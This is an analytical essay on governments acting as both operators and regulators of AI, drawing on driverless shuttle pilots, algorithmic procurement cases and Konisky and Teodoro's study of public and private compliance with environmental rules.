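# Governments as both operators and regulators of AI: what they learn and what interests they acquire

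## Background: the government as buyer, operator and regulator

Governments write safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI) and also use it. Public bodies use AI to run driverless shuttles, score benefit claims and match faces. The OECD noted in *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey* that global discussion treats governments mainly as regulators of AI or investors in it, although they also build and use it.

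US federal agencies listed 3,611 uses of AI in their public inventory for 2025, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. That is about five times the 2023 figure, by the count in Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The agencies classed 445 of these uses as "high-impact", meaning the system's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies do not have to report their uses.

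### Three roles in one shuttle

A driverless shuttle on a fixed route through a US city center can involve three government bodies. The Federal Transit Administration (FTA), which funds local public transport, provides part of the money. The city's transit agency chooses the vehicles and pays a company to run and maintain them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), a separate federal body, sets the safety standards that new vehicles must meet. Jacksonville, Florida, has had a similar line since mid-2025, run by a company called Beep on a five-year contract (Robotics and Automation News, 2025).

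A buyer pays for a system and sets the terms of the purchase. The transit agency does most of this here, but FTA does some too, because it attaches conditions to the funding it provides.

An operator runs the system in its own fleet or services, directly or through a contractor. The transit agency is therefore the operator of the shuttle even if none of its own employees work on the vehicles. Similarly, under the disability rules summarised in FTA's *Official Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026), a public body that contracts out a service has the same duties to disabled passengers as if it ran the service itself.

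A regulator sets or enforces binding safety rules for a whole class of systems. NHTSA is the regulator for the shuttle's driving safety. FTA makes transit agencies check their vehicles' paperwork, but it disclaims the regulator's role, stating that NHTSA, "not FTA", administers the vehicle standards.

NHTSA uses the word "operator" more narrowly. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) defines the operator as the entity operating the vehicle on a public road. The order requires companies that NHTSA has named on a list to report crashes of automated vehicles. If a transit agency contracts out a shuttle, the contractor or the maker of the driving software would presumably report a crash, and the agency might never file a report.

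A government has a dual role when it both operates and regulates the same kind of system. A single agency that does both also has a dual role, and the difference between the two cases is important.

### How governments divide the roles

The most concentrated arrangement puts both roles in one agency. Something close to it already exists for federal AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office whose memoranda bind agencies in their own use of AI, writes the rules for high-impact systems, but the agency that runs a system also tests it and assesses its impact. This may not count as regulation. *Regulating Government in a 'Managerial' Age* (Hood and Scott, 2000) sets three conditions for calling a relationship regulatory: one organisation tries to shape another's behaviour, it has an official mandate to do so, and it stands at arm's length from the body it oversees.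 An overseer at arm's length cannot issue day-to-day orders or move the other body's staff and money at will, so it has to set general standards and check whether the other body meets them. Inside one agency the same chief can usually command both sides, so by Hood and Scott's definition the relationship is closer to management.

In a looser arrangement, two agencies under one executive hold the roles. The Federal Transit Administration, which pays for driverless shuttles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which can order their recall, both answer to the US Secretary of Transportation. They have separate staffs and statutes, but the secretary can settle a dispute between them privately. The regulator's usual threats are also weak here. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, give the example of the Environmental Protection Agency, which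 could hardly put the US Navy out of business for breaking environmental rules.

Different levels of government can also hold the two roles, as when a city runs the shuttle and a federal agency regulates it. The city has its own voters and budget, and no federal official can dismiss its transit chief. But as Konisky and Teodoro point out, a fine on a public agency falls on the same public that the regulator is supposed to serve. Regulators may also identify with the managers of such agencies as fellow public servants.

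Finally, a contractor may run the system for the state. The regulator can then fine the contractor or ground its vehicles, as it could with any other company. The public body still has something to lose, because it chose the supplier and promised the service, but its stake is less direct and it can replace the contractor.

Real cases mix these. The city shuttle has two agencies in one federal department, two levels of government and a contractor, all at once.

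The potential benefits and risks of a dual role are both greatest when a single agency operates and regulates an AI system, and smallest when a contractor runs it. In a single agency, engineers who saw a system fail can directly tell the people who draft the rules what went wrong. But the official who would have to announce that the system is unsafe may also be the one who launched it. When a contractor runs the system, this conflict of interest is weaker, but the firm holds the knowledge, and the government gets it only if a rule or contract clause requires the firm to share it.

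Separating the functions is not obviously the right answer. For authorities that combine several functions, the OECD suggested asking how often the functions would actually conflict, whether the conflict is avoidable, and whether one institution could settle it internally better than two could by talking to each other.

### What there is to know

Regulatory knowledge is what a regulator must know to write and enforce good rules. There are several kinds, and a regulator can have a lot of one and little of another.

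The most obvious thing a government learns from operating an AI system is how it fails and how often. Before its first crash-reporting order in 2021, NHTSA had only limited sources of timely crash notices, and these were inconsistent across manufacturers. Companies must now report a crash within five days if someone is killed or taken to hospital, a pedestrian or cyclist is hit, an air bag deploys or an automated vehicle needs a tow. But the order covers only crashes, which it defines by physical impact with another road user or with property. If a shuttle brakes hard for a shadow and throws a standing passenger to the floor without hitting anything, the incident appears to fall outside that definition, though the transit agency running the shuttle would hear about it the same afternoon.

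A regulator can have records of many accidents and still not know which test would have identified the risk beforehand. FTA faces a small version of this problem when a manufacturer automates a bus model that has already passed FTA's testing programme. The manufacturer generally has to repeat only the tests whose results FTA would expect to differ significantly, so FTA staff have to know which tests those are.

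A system's operating limits, which engineers call its operational design domain, are the roads, speeds and weather for which the maker designed it. Investigators often want to know first whether a vehicle was within these limits when it crashed. That is one of three items in a crash report that a company may ask NHTSA to keep confidential, so a city thinking of buying the same shuttle might not see the answer, although NHTSA would.

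Compliance costs are hard to judge without running a service. Federal disability rules require transit staff to help passengers who need it with ramps and wheelchair restraints, which is simple when a driver or attendant is aboard. Robotic substitutes exist, but the Federal Transit Administration says more research is needed to determine whether some of them meet the standards. An agency that tries to run a shuttle with no staff aboard will soon learn how much it costs to comply with the rule, and perhaps also why the rule exists.

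The last kind is knowing what to demand of suppliers, such as access to the vehicle's logs or notice before a software update. A buyer tends to learn this after signing a contract that omits such terms. One of FTA's stated purposes in funding automated-bus pilots is to bring transit agencies, researchers and industry together to learn and share, but their lessons must still reach NHTSA before they can affect a vehicle standard.

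### What there is to lose

Operating a system also gives a government interests in it, the most obvious of which is financial. A private company can often pass the cost of a stricter rule on to its customers if its competitors face the same rule, but Konisky and Teodoro argue that a public manager has to win political support for the extra spending. A new requirement for the shuttle therefore means that its manager has to persuade the city council to fund the change, as well as get the engineering done.

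An agency that operates AI also acquires an interest in protecting its reputation. *Jacksonville's NAVI Project Charts a New Course for Autonomous Public Transportation* (Roman, 2026) quotes Jacksonville officials as saying that driverless public transport "can be safely and successfully deployed today". They may well be right, but an agency that has said so in public will find it harder to report later that the vehicles need another year of testing.

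An agency's mission can also give it an interest. One of the aims FTA lists for its bus automation work is to help the domestic market for automated buses grow. Nobody at FTA gains personally if the market grows, but the office will have failed at part of its task if the market declines, whatever the reason.

Dependence on a supplier is the interest most specific to AI. Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72 per cent of the fully deployed federal AI uses for which agencies gave any details of the system's development. An agency with no staff able to run a replacement could lose the service as well as the product if a strict rule disqualified its supplier.

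Not all of these interests lead governments to favor weak rules. An operator whose name is on the shuttle may fear a serious crash more than any regulator does, and so want stricter standards.

A body has an institutional conflict of interest when it must judge a system impartially but its budget, reputation or mission depends on the system's success. Most ethics rules address a different kind of conflict, which Fung and Thompson's *Conflict of interest in government* describes as a tension between the public interest that an official's role dictates and a secondary interest influenced by private life. An official who owned shares in the shuttle company, or had a job offer from it, would have this kind of conflict.

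The standard remedy for a private conflict of interest is to have someone else make the decision. Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, in *Conflicts of interest and corrupt conduct* (2025), tells officials with a real conflict that they must not make the decision unless nobody else can be appointed to do so. It recognises competing duties, such as those of a government representative who sits on a board, as a source of conflict alongside financial and personal interests. But its advice is for individuals, who can disclose the conflict, step aside or give up the other post.

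The Commission's exception is close to the normal case for an institution. When the law gives one agency the power to set a standard, there is usually no other agency that can take over if the first has a stake in the answer. Replacing the officials does not help, because their successors inherit the same budget and mission. The conflict remains even if everyone involved is scrupulous and owns no shares in anything. It gives the agency a reason to favor one outcome, but does not show that its decision was biased.

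### The three forms of a safety norm

A safety norm is any standard that determines, within a field, how safe a system must be or how its operator must show that it is safe enough. Governments influence these norms by passing laws and in other ways. The norms take three forms.

A binding rule applies to everyone in its scope, whether or not they have agreed to it. NHTSA's vehicle standards and crash-reporting order are binding, as are the disability-access rules. Violating the crash-reporting order can bring civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. The disability-access rules cover a shuttle open to the public even if the city alone pays for it or the service is a temporary pilot.

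A contract condition binds only those who sign the contract or take the grant. A transit agency that buys a shuttle with FTA money generally has to confirm that the vehicle carries the manufacturer's safety certification label and keep the certification on file for later review. Buses acquired with FTA grants must generally also go through FTA's testing programme. A city that spent only its own money would be exempt from that programme but still subject to every binding rule.

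Customary practice is what competent people in the field do without being legally required to. The Department of Transportation's voluntary guidance on automated driving encourages companies to keep a documented process for assessing, testing and validating their systems. A company that ignores the guidance breaks no law, but its customers and insurers may ask why.

Voluntary standards can become part of the law. The scale that sorts automated vehicles into levels, from driver assistance at Level 1 to full automation at Level 5, began as an engineering society's voluntary taxonomy. NHTSA then incorporated it by reference into its crash-reporting order, so a company's legal duties now depend partly on its system's level. A purchasing contract can be an intermediate step between a voluntary standard and a legal requirement, which is one reason to discuss the government's role as buyer alongside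 its roles as operator and regulator.

### Three views of the dual role

One view is that running AI systems makes governments better at regulating them. Another is that it gives governments an interest in weak rules. This view has roots in a 1977 essay by James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal, which Konisky and Teodoro later took up. A third view is that governments should keep both roles but separate them, so that the regulator can learn from the operator's experience without letting the operator's interests decide the rules.

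## First view: running AI systems makes governments better regulators

The argument that governments learn to regulate AI by running it has four steps. First, firms know things about their systems that regulators need to know but do not. Second, a government that runs a system sees what outsiders miss, such as near misses, repair records and the ways staff work around faults. Third, staff with that experience ask suppliers better questions and write testable rules. Fourth, their knowledge reaches the officials who write the rules. If this last step fails, a city can run an excellent shuttle service and add nothing to regulation.

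### What firms know

In May 2016 a Tesla Model S hit a truck that was crossing a Florida highway, killing the car's driver, Joshua Brown. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was on and did not detect the truck. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes but does not write vehicle rules. Tesla volunteered its data, so the NTSB soon learned what had happened inside the car, but it did not learn the cause. *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes an investigator who said the data showed that detection had failed but were "not sufficient to let us know why".

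In *Machine learning, social learning and the governance of self-driving cars*, Stilgoe uses the crash as an example of what he calls the "privatization of learning". By the time NHTSA finished its investigation, in January 2017, Tesla had already changed the system through wireless updates. Tesla was also one of the few carmakers that did not follow NHTSA's guidance on crash-data recorders, so investigators depended on its goodwill. California asked companies to report "disengagements", the moments when the software fails and a human has to take over, but these reports provided little of the missing information. Tesla claimed that its customers had driven more than a billion miles on Autopilot by the end of 2016, but its report to California covered only four test cars and 550 miles.

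NHTSA's crash-reporting order has since given federal officials more information about crashes. Cities have usually known less. Chatman and Moran (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles in the United States*, interviewed about 20 people at cities, transit agencies, regional planning bodies and vehicle companies. Nearly all the public officials said that companies gave them too little information for planning, even when they had a formal partnership. Officials wanted basic facts, such as how many vehicles a company was running locally and where.

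Regulators lack information that firms hold, but they could also get it by ordering firms to hand it over. Stilgoe's main proposal is that companies share data, as airlines must after a crash, and he does not call for government-run fleets. The first view holds only if running a system teaches a government something it could not learn through a reporting rule.

### A braking fault seen from two cities

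Suppose a city runs a self-driving shuttle on a downtown loop, with an attendant aboard, and the shuttle starts to brake hard at one corner on sunny afternoons. It does this eleven times in three weeks. The twelfth time, a car hits the shuttle from behind and a passenger goes to hospital. In a second city, a private firm runs an identical shuttle with the same fault, and it has the same crash. Officials there have only the published version of the crash report that the firm files with NHTSA.

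| Event | What the city running the shuttle can learn | What the other city can learn from the public report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eleven hard stops without a collision | Times and places, from attendants and passengers' complaints | Nothing |
| Attendants start taking manual control before the corner | The workaround, from shift notes or from riding along | Nothing |
| Mechanics clean and realign a sensor twice | The repair history, if the contractor shares it | Nothing |
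| The collision | The attendant's account, video and perhaps the vehicle's logs | The month, city, weather, speed and worst injury; the firm may ask NHTSA to withhold its description of the crash |
| The supplier updates the software | Whether the hard stops become rarer | Nothing, unless there is another reportable crash |
| The reason the software saw an obstacle | Only what the supplier can and will explain | Usually nothing |

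Most of what the first city's staff know comes from the three weeks before anyone was hurt. They can calculate the number of hard stops per hundred trips and check whether the software update reduced it. They could use this to write a rule requiring operators to log every stop above a certain braking force and withdraw a vehicle if the rate passes a limit. An official who had read only the crash report might reasonably blame the driver of the car behind.

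Neither city learns why the software made the mistake. Even the supplier may not know, if the software learned to recognise obstacles from examples. Stilgoe describes Google engineers who could not find out why their own image-recognition system was misidentifying people. A government that runs a machine-learning system learns what the system does. That is often sufficient to write a performance rule, but not to diagnose a fault.

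The city also has very few vehicles. Gill Pratt of Toyota has said it would take a trillion miles of testing to be reasonably sure that self-driving cars are safe. That may be too demanding, but a city can't learn from a downtown loop how often its shuttle would kill someone. An operator's knowledge is most useful for frequent, minor faults, some of which are early signs of serious ones.

A 2017 crash in Las Vegas shows how much such details can matter to a rule. *How to Make Sense of Bus Transit Automation?* (Martelaro, Fox and colleagues, 2022) describes how a reversing truck hit a driverless shuttle at low speed after the shuttle had correctly stopped. The attendant, who had three years' experience driving full-size buses, pressed the emergency button but did not have time to switch to manual mode and move out of the way. The attendant and Keolis, the company operating the shuttle, said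 the manual mode was not designed for emergencies. The shuttle would have met a rule requiring an attendant able to take control, at least on paper, but a rule setting a maximum time for taking control might have exposed the problem beforehand. However, the NTSB published these details, so any regulator could read them without having run a shuttle.

### What cities learned from their own shuttles

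Chatman and Moran concluded that publicly led shuttles gave cities their best opportunity to shape automated vehicle testing, while private tests often left cities without enough information to judge them. In Las Vegas, their fullest example, the city first tested a shuttle for ten days on a closed street, then ran it with partners on a downtown loop for a year, carrying about 32,000 riders. The city closed the route to traffic in one direction for the first week, connected the shuttle to the traffic lights, and surveyed riders before and after each trip. Afterward, city staff thought a driverless shuttle would still need someone aboard to help passengers, and they used the experience to plan a second route.

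Arlington, Texas, began with two leased shuttles on a path in its stadium district, with a city employee aboard as the operator. It then moved to an on-road service run by Drive.AI. The city learned that shuttles differ a lot in speed and capacity and so suit different uses. Staff preferred the newer service partly because it took up less of public employees' time. This is a problem for the first view, because the arrangement most convenient for a busy city is probably also the one that teaches it least. Arlington also explicitly aimed to make residents comfortable with automated vehicles, and a demonstration meant to reassure people may not be a very good way to find faults.

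This evidence modestly supports the claim that operators learn more. Chatman and Moran chose places that were already active in the field, and only two of the ten cities they compared had public shuttles. Their finding about public shuttles is mainly that cities had more influence, not that they better understood how the vehicles fail. Most of the lessons that city staff reported were about running the next service. Lessons of that kind, such as how to choose better routes, may not help NHTSA write safety standards.

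The comparison of state laws raises a further difficulty, because the two cities that gained experience from public shuttles had almost no power to use it in writing rules. Nevada barred its cities from imposing taxes, fees or other requirements on companies operating automated vehicles, and Texas barred its cities from regulating the vehicles at all.

Boston had that power and learned about self-driving vehicles without running any. Massachusetts let each city decide whether to allow testing, and Boston gave companies access in stages. It first confined tests to an industrial park, then opened a nearby district, and in June 2018 let nuTonomy test across the city. The company had to document safe driving at each stage, and Boston required quarterly reports. City officials learned, among other things, that the vehicles sometimes struggled to stay centred where snowy winters had worn away the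 lane markings.

Boston is the best counterexample to the claim that a government must operate a system to understand it. But Chatman and Moran warn that few cities may copy it, because setting objective standards for each stage takes a lot of technical expertise or specialised consultants. A regulator with the power to demand reports still needs to know what to ask for.

### Turning experience into rules

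Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) argue in *Procurement as Policy* that designing a machine-learning system involves making policy, because someone has to decide what the system should predict, which data it should learn from and how certain it must be before it acts. In a system that looks for benefit fraud, for example, requiring less certainty catches more fraud but also accuses more innocent people. An agency that treats the system as an ordinary purchase leaves this decision to the vendor, often without realizing it. If the agency decides for itself, it has to learn how the two effects trade off, which a regulator of such systems would also need to know.

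They want agencies to justify important design choices publicly, as they would justify a regulation, rather than simply run more AI. They also want agencies to use what they call "contestable design", meaning systems that expose their built-in choices and let staff question and change them. On this account, what an agency learns depends on how much it takes part in the design, so using a closed product for ten years might teach it very little.

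Mulligan and Bamberger looked to two federal teams, both set up under President Obama, for expertise. The US Digital Service temporarily brought in engineers and designers from outside government. 18F, an office in the General Services Administration, helped agencies build products and fix technical problems. Both teams also wrote guidance, including joint web design standards with templates, code and performance guidelines. This is some evidence that people who have built systems can write specific, usable standards. But those standards were for government websites, where mistakes do less harm and are easier to see than in a fraud model or a shuttle, and nobody outside government had to follow them.

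The White House also values practical experience. The Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the memorandum that sets the rules for high-impact AI, tells agencies to focus recruitment on people who have designed, deployed and scaled AI systems in high-impact settings. But the purpose is to help agencies use AI, not to staff the offices that regulate companies.

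Experience can also narrow a rule-writer's view. Someone who has worked with only one supplier's shuttle may write a standard that fits that shuttle and excludes a safer design. Arlington had some protection against this because it had tried two services. An official drafting a national standard would need experience with many more, or would need to check the proposed rule against systems that work differently.

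### When the contractor keeps the knowledge

The most serious objection is that governments that nominally run AI often don't know how the systems work. Mulligan and Bamberger provide much of the evidence. Wisconsin's courts used COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk that a defendant will reoffend, when sentencing people. Eric Loomis challenged this practice up to the state's supreme court, but the courts still could not determine how the program took gender into account. By 2017, Wisconsin had used COMPAS in thousands of cases. That year, the US Solicitor General conceded that the use of gender in such scores raised a serious constitutional question, but advised the US Supreme Court not to take the case, partly because it was unclear how COMPAS used gender.

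The problem extended beyond one state. Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study in which Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman sent public-records requests about six algorithmic programs to 42 agencies in 23 states. Only one jurisdiction, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, could supply both its algorithm and substantial detail about how it was developed. Most agencies had no record of what problem the model was supposed to solve or how to measure its success.

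These cases fit the first view less well than the shuttles do, I think because they give users less feedback about errors. A passenger notices when a shuttle brakes for no reason, but a judge who receives a wrong risk score can't tell from the number that it is wrong.

 Unless someone later checks the scores against what defendants did, years of use can leave an agency no wiser.

One reply is that agencies can require access to data in their contracts. The Office of Management and Budget recommends that agencies keep sufficient rights to government data and to any improvements a vendor makes to it. It also encourages them to keep testing purchased AI in real-world conditions. An agency that cannot see a high-impact system's code, model or data must test the system another way before deploying it, for example by sending it queries and studying the answers. Such tests could have shown whether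 changing only a defendant's recorded gender changed a COMPAS score, even if the vendor kept its formula secret.

Access is of little use without people who can interpret the results. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a study by Congress's auditors, examined 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies. Some officials told GAO they had difficulty getting hold of data scientists and other experts to evaluate contractors' proposals. Local governments are even less likely to have such experts on staff, according to *Public Procurement for Responsible AI?* (2024).

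Governments can keep some of the knowledge when a contractor runs the system. The United Network for Organ Sharing worked under contract to run the algorithms that allocate donated organs in the United States, but Mulligan and Bamberger note that the factors and their weights were public. Committees of specialists debated the policies, and the federal health department oversaw them. Officials and doctors had recognised from the start that the formula involved political as well as technical choices, so they did not leave it to the supplier.

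Data-access clauses raise a problem for the first view. If a contract can require a supplier to hand over its logs, a law could require every company to do so, including those that sell nothing to the government. Operating AI systems still gives governments practice in deciding which logs are useful.

### Getting the lessons to the people who write rules

Agencies also lose knowledge when staff leave. Chatman and Moran published within a year of starting their research, and they already describe four of the public officials they quote as having left their posts. Staff exchanges are the usual response. For example, a transit engineer could spend a year at NHTSA and share what they know about the shuttle's history. The Digital Service's temporary tours spread expertise between agencies in a similar way, but such arrangements need lasting political support. In January 2025 President Trump turned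 the Digital Service into the US DOGE Service, and GSA closed 18F that March.

Even when the staff stay, the offices that run AI may not talk to those that write rules for it. New York City set up a task force to recommend how the city should review its automated decision systems. According to Mulligan and Bamberger, two of its members testified in April 2019 that the city had not identified a single system to them. The members had begun to design a standard set of questions for developers and operators, but said that the city made them abandon it. The city had plenty of experience running these systems, but the people responsible for proposing rules had no access to it.

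Federal agencies have trouble passing on what they learn from buying AI, even to other agencies that buy it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and the General Services Administration (GSA) were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, because their policies did not require it. The White House wanted agencies to share such knowledge through an online repository run by GSA, but officials at all four agencies said they were not prepared to do so. The lessons included what data rights and tests to put in a contract, and a regulator would want to know that too. All four agencies accepted GAO's recommendation to start collecting such lessons.

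Even then, agencies that buy AI might not share what they learn with regulators. The Office of Management and Budget justifies federal adoption of AI on the grounds of better public services, greater efficiency and American leadership in the technology. It does not list learning to regulate as a reason, and its memorandum expressly excludes agencies' rules for AI used outside government. It also set up a council of Chief AI Officers to coordinate AI in agencies' own programs and operations. An agency could therefore follow the whole memorandum without telling any regulator what it had learned.

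Published evaluations would solve part of this problem, because rule-writers can read them without knowing whom to call, and they remain available after the people who wrote them have left. Martelaro and colleagues want the Department of Transportation to invest in collecting data on automated transit and sharing it among agencies, so that safety requirements can be based on data. A useful evaluation of the braking fault would give the number of hard stops, the attendants' workaround, and the results before and after the software update. The city would have to be willing to publish this about its own shuttle.

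## Second view: running AI systems gives governments a stake in weak rules

If a city publishes a full account of its shuttle's braking fault, passengers may stay away, the council may cancel the service, and NHTSA may order a recall. The staff who know most about the fault therefore have some reason to keep quiet about it and to hope that no new rule forces them to fix it in a hurry. On the second view, any government that runs AI systems acquires this kind of interest, even if nobody involved is corrupt.

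### Why a public operator might resist a safety rule

Suppose NHTSA proposed that every driverless shuttle carry a second sensor for detecting obstacles. The transit manager of a city that runs these shuttles would have to ask the council for the money and explain why a service the city presented as safe at launch now needs more equipment.

The manager can also appeal to officials above the regulator. The mayor can call a member of Congress, who can call the Secretary of Transportation. Konisky told Indiana Public Media (2019) that agencies struggling to meet environmental rules can seek relief from political officials. Companies do this too, but a mayor doesn't need to hire a lobbyist and can claim to speak for the same public that the rule protects.

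If the regulator fines the city, taxpayers pay. A company's managers don't usually pay its fines personally either, but its shareholders can sell their shares and its customers can go elsewhere, which people who depend on the only downtown shuttle can't do.

Officials may also find it awkward to punish one another, especially if, as the first view holds, regulators learn a lot from public operators. If NHTSA learned about hard stops mainly because cities volunteered their records, fining the most candid city would discourage the others from sharing theirs.

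These are mostly reasons to break or escape a rule. A government ends up with weaker rules for everyone only if its operators can also influence the people who write them. A city has little influence over NHTSA's vehicle standards, but the Secretary of Transportation, whose department funds and regulates shuttles, has a lot.

### Wilson and Rachal's question

The classic statement of this argument is James Q. Wilson and Patricia Rachal's *Can the government regulate itself?* (1977). They argued that many public goals require one agency to change how another behaves, and that even efficient, responsive agencies may fail at this. They thought this problem might be more important than the slowness and inefficiency people usually complain about in bureaucracies.

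Koppell (1998), in *Differentiating Regulation of Public and Private Institutions*, summarises the four obstacles they described. One is money. The health department can threaten to withhold Medicare and Medicaid payments from a private hospital, but it has no such hold over veterans' hospitals, which Congress funds separately. Another is that public bodies have competing goals. The Boston Housing Authority defended its terrible record on housing-code violations by saying that it also had to keep rents low.

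The remaining obstacles concern authority. The federal office responsible for improving agencies' hiring had no control over their budgets, staff or structure, whereas the government could end a company's contract or sue the company. Agencies could also find allies elsewhere in government. Wilson and Rachal believed that the separation of powers kept courts from settling disputes between agencies.

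The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation that sells electricity, became the standard example. It resisted applying two environmental laws to its Tellico Dam and lost a series of administrative and court battles. It then won an exemption for the dam from Congress, as Konisky and Teodoro recount. A private developer could have lobbied for the same exemption but would probably have found it harder to get.

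Wilson and Rachal concluded that "large-scale public enterprise and widespread public regulation may be incompatible". People who wanted more regulation might therefore have to leave daily management in private hands. For shuttles, this would mean that a government serious about regulation should let companies run them.

Koppell objected that all their examples were of public bodies. Without private ones for comparison, they could show at most that government has trouble regulating anybody. Cutting off a private hospital's funds is also a blunt and politically improbable threat. Companies are often good at applying political pressure too, with more money than public bodies and fewer restrictions on how they use it.

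He then compared 16 published case studies of regulation, eight of public bodies and eight of private ones. Regulators had a cooperative relationship with four of the public bodies and two of the private ones. That might mean cooperation works, or that the public bodies had captured their regulators. Courts were active in four public cases and two private ones, contrary to Wilson and Rachal's claim about the judiciary. Koppell coded the cases himself and called the results preliminary, and a difference of two cases is very weak evidence.

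TVA may also be too unusual to generalise from. *Not Just Another Utility* (Welton, Phillips and Luke, 2025) examines how TVA's disappointing record is often used to argue against public power, and relates that record to TVA's particular institutional design. Robert Durant documented TVA's resistance to clean air and water rules in a 1985 book, but he was in the end optimistic that government could regulate itself.

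### Konisky and Teodoro's theory

Almost forty years after Wilson and Rachal's essay, Konisky and Teodoro tested the idea on thousands of facilities. Their theory begins with a facility's managers, who compare the cost of obeying a rule with the expected cost of breaking it. They give the argument in words, but it amounts to saying that a facility complies when

D + S < pF + R

D is the direct cost of compliance, such as equipment, and S is the cost of securing the money to pay for it. On the other side, p is the chance of a penalty, F is its size, and R covers other losses from a violation, such as lost customers or a lower share price.

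Konisky and Teodoro assume that D and F are the same for public and private facilities. They expect S to be higher for a public agency, because its managers have to win political support for the spending. They expect p to be lower because regulators hesitate to punish public agencies, and R to be lower because these agencies face less competition.

For example, suppose a new sensor costs $100,000 and the fine for operating without it is $200,000. A private shuttle company would spend another $10,000 arranging the finance, has a 50% chance of being fined, and would lose $50,000 of business after a violation. Complying would cost it $110,000 and violating the rule would cost $150,000 on average, so it buys the sensor. A city would spend $40,000 worth of effort getting the money through its council, has a 40% chance of being fined, and would lose only $10,000 in other ways. Complying would cost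 it $140,000 and violating the rule would cost $90,000 on average, so it doesn't buy the sensor, even though it faces the same price and the same fine.

The theory doesn't depend on public bodies being less sensitive to fines, since F is the same for both. If managers do care less about a fine that taxpayers pay, the gap should be wider.

The regulator makes a similar calculation. It punishes a violation if tolerating it would be worse for the regulator than punishing it, taking into account the risk that a court or legislature will overturn the penalty. Konisky and Teodoro cite earlier research finding that public agencies are more likely than private firms to win such appeals. They therefore predict that agencies will commit more violations than firms, and that regulators will be less likely to punish agencies severely.

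### Testing it on power plants, hospitals and water utilities

The test needed public and private bodies that do the same work under the same rules. Konisky and Teodoro used the Environmental Protection Agency's records on two laws. The Clean Air Act data covered 3,102 power plants (11% public) and 1,009 hospitals (18% public) from 2000 to 2011. The Safe Drinking Water Act data covered 4,277 water utilities (about 89% public), each serving at least 10,000 people, from 2010 to 2013.

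They used regressions to estimate how much public ownership matters when other measured characteristics are equal. The models accounted for state, year, the facility's violations in the previous year, and its county's poverty, income, unemployment and racial make-up. The air models also accounted for past inspections and whether the facility was a major source of pollution, and the water models for the utility's size and type of water supply.

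| Outcome | Public compared with private | Absolute difference | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any Clean Air Act noncompliance in a year | 9% more likely | About 1 more per 100 facilities | Yes |
| "High-priority violator" status, for serious breaches | 20% more likely | About 1 more per 100 facilities | Yes |
| Drinking-water health violations | 14% more | About 2 more a year per 100 utilities | Yes |
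| Drinking-water monitoring violations | 29% more | About 18 more a year per 100 utilities | Yes |
| Any punitive measure for breaking the Clean Air Act | 1% less likely | Close to zero | No |
| A fine for breaking the Clean Air Act | 20% less likely | About 5 fewer per 100 cases | Yes |
| Formal enforcement after a drinking-water violation | Less likely | About 3 fewer per 100 cases | No |

A utility commits a health violation when it exceeds a limit on a contaminant or fails to use a required treatment. Monitoring violations are procedural, such as missing a sample or reporting a problem late. Konisky and Teodoro consider the monitoring result the better evidence about ownership, because a dirty river can cause a utility to exceed a contaminant limit, while whether it takes its samples depends only on its staff.

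The evidence on compliance is much stronger than the evidence on enforcement. All four compliance gaps are statistically significant, meaning that chance would rarely produce gaps so large. Only one enforcement gap, the one for fines, is significant. Regulators were about as likely to take some punitive step against a public plant as against a private one, but they were less likely to impose a fine on the public plant.

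Konisky and Teodoro still count the drinking-water enforcement gap as support for their theory, partly because their data include nearly every large utility in the country. That coverage establishes that regulators took formal action somewhat less often against public violators than against private ones in those years. But the gap is weak evidence that ownership was the reason, because a gap at least this large, in either direction, would arise by chance about 18% of the time if ownership made no difference.

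### What the comparison cannot rule out

Public facilities may simply be older than private ones. The water models include a rough measure of age (whether the federal database first listed the system after 1981), but the air models have none. A public hospital with a fifty-year-old boiler might violate the Clean Air Act more often than a private one with a new boiler, regardless of the politics of its budget.

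Public facilities may also be poorer in ways that county statistics miss. A public hospital can serve the poorest patients in a rich county. Konisky and Teodoro acknowledge that public bodies are often providers of last resort, and some cities may have taken over water systems because private owners had neglected them. If regulators fine poorer violators less, poverty could explain part of the gap in fines.

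They also did not measure the political part of the theory directly. Their data do not include how hard managers found it to raise money or how often they asked politicians for help. A public utility that misses water samples because it is badly run looks the same in the data as one whose council refused to pay for another technician. Following the same plants before and after a change of owner would help separate these explanations.

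The true gap may also be larger than the data show. Konisky and Teodoro cite evidence that if states under-report water violations unevenly, they are more likely to leave out those of public utilities. However, when Konisky and Teodoro widened the Clean Air Act analysis from plants and hospitals to all facilities that must report federally, public ones still did worse, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. An earlier study of drinking water, by Scott Wallsten and Katrina Kosec, concluded that ownership made little difference. Konisky and Teodoro reply that the study's own results contain several differences, which broadly agree with their findings after accounting for the methods used.

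### From drinking water to AI

The finding about monitoring violations probably applies best to AI. Rules for government AI consist largely of procedures, such as testing a system, writing an impact assessment, and monitoring the system after launch. These resemble taking water samples on time, the kind of duty on which public utilities did worst. A later section covers how well federal agencies have carried out their own AI procedures.

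Other parts of the theory carry over less well to AI, such as its assumption that the regulator knows about every violation. A laboratory can measure the lead in a glass of water, but there is often no agreed test for whether a benefit-fraud model wrongly accuses too many people. An agency that breaks such a rule may not know it, and its regulator is even less likely to know. Undetected violations would make penalties rarer for everyone and would especially protect whoever controls the records.

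Many vehicle-safety duties also fall on the manufacturer, so NHTSA can order a recall of a city's shuttles without fining the city. The theory fits better where the duty falls on the public operator, as with disability access or the rules for high-impact AI.

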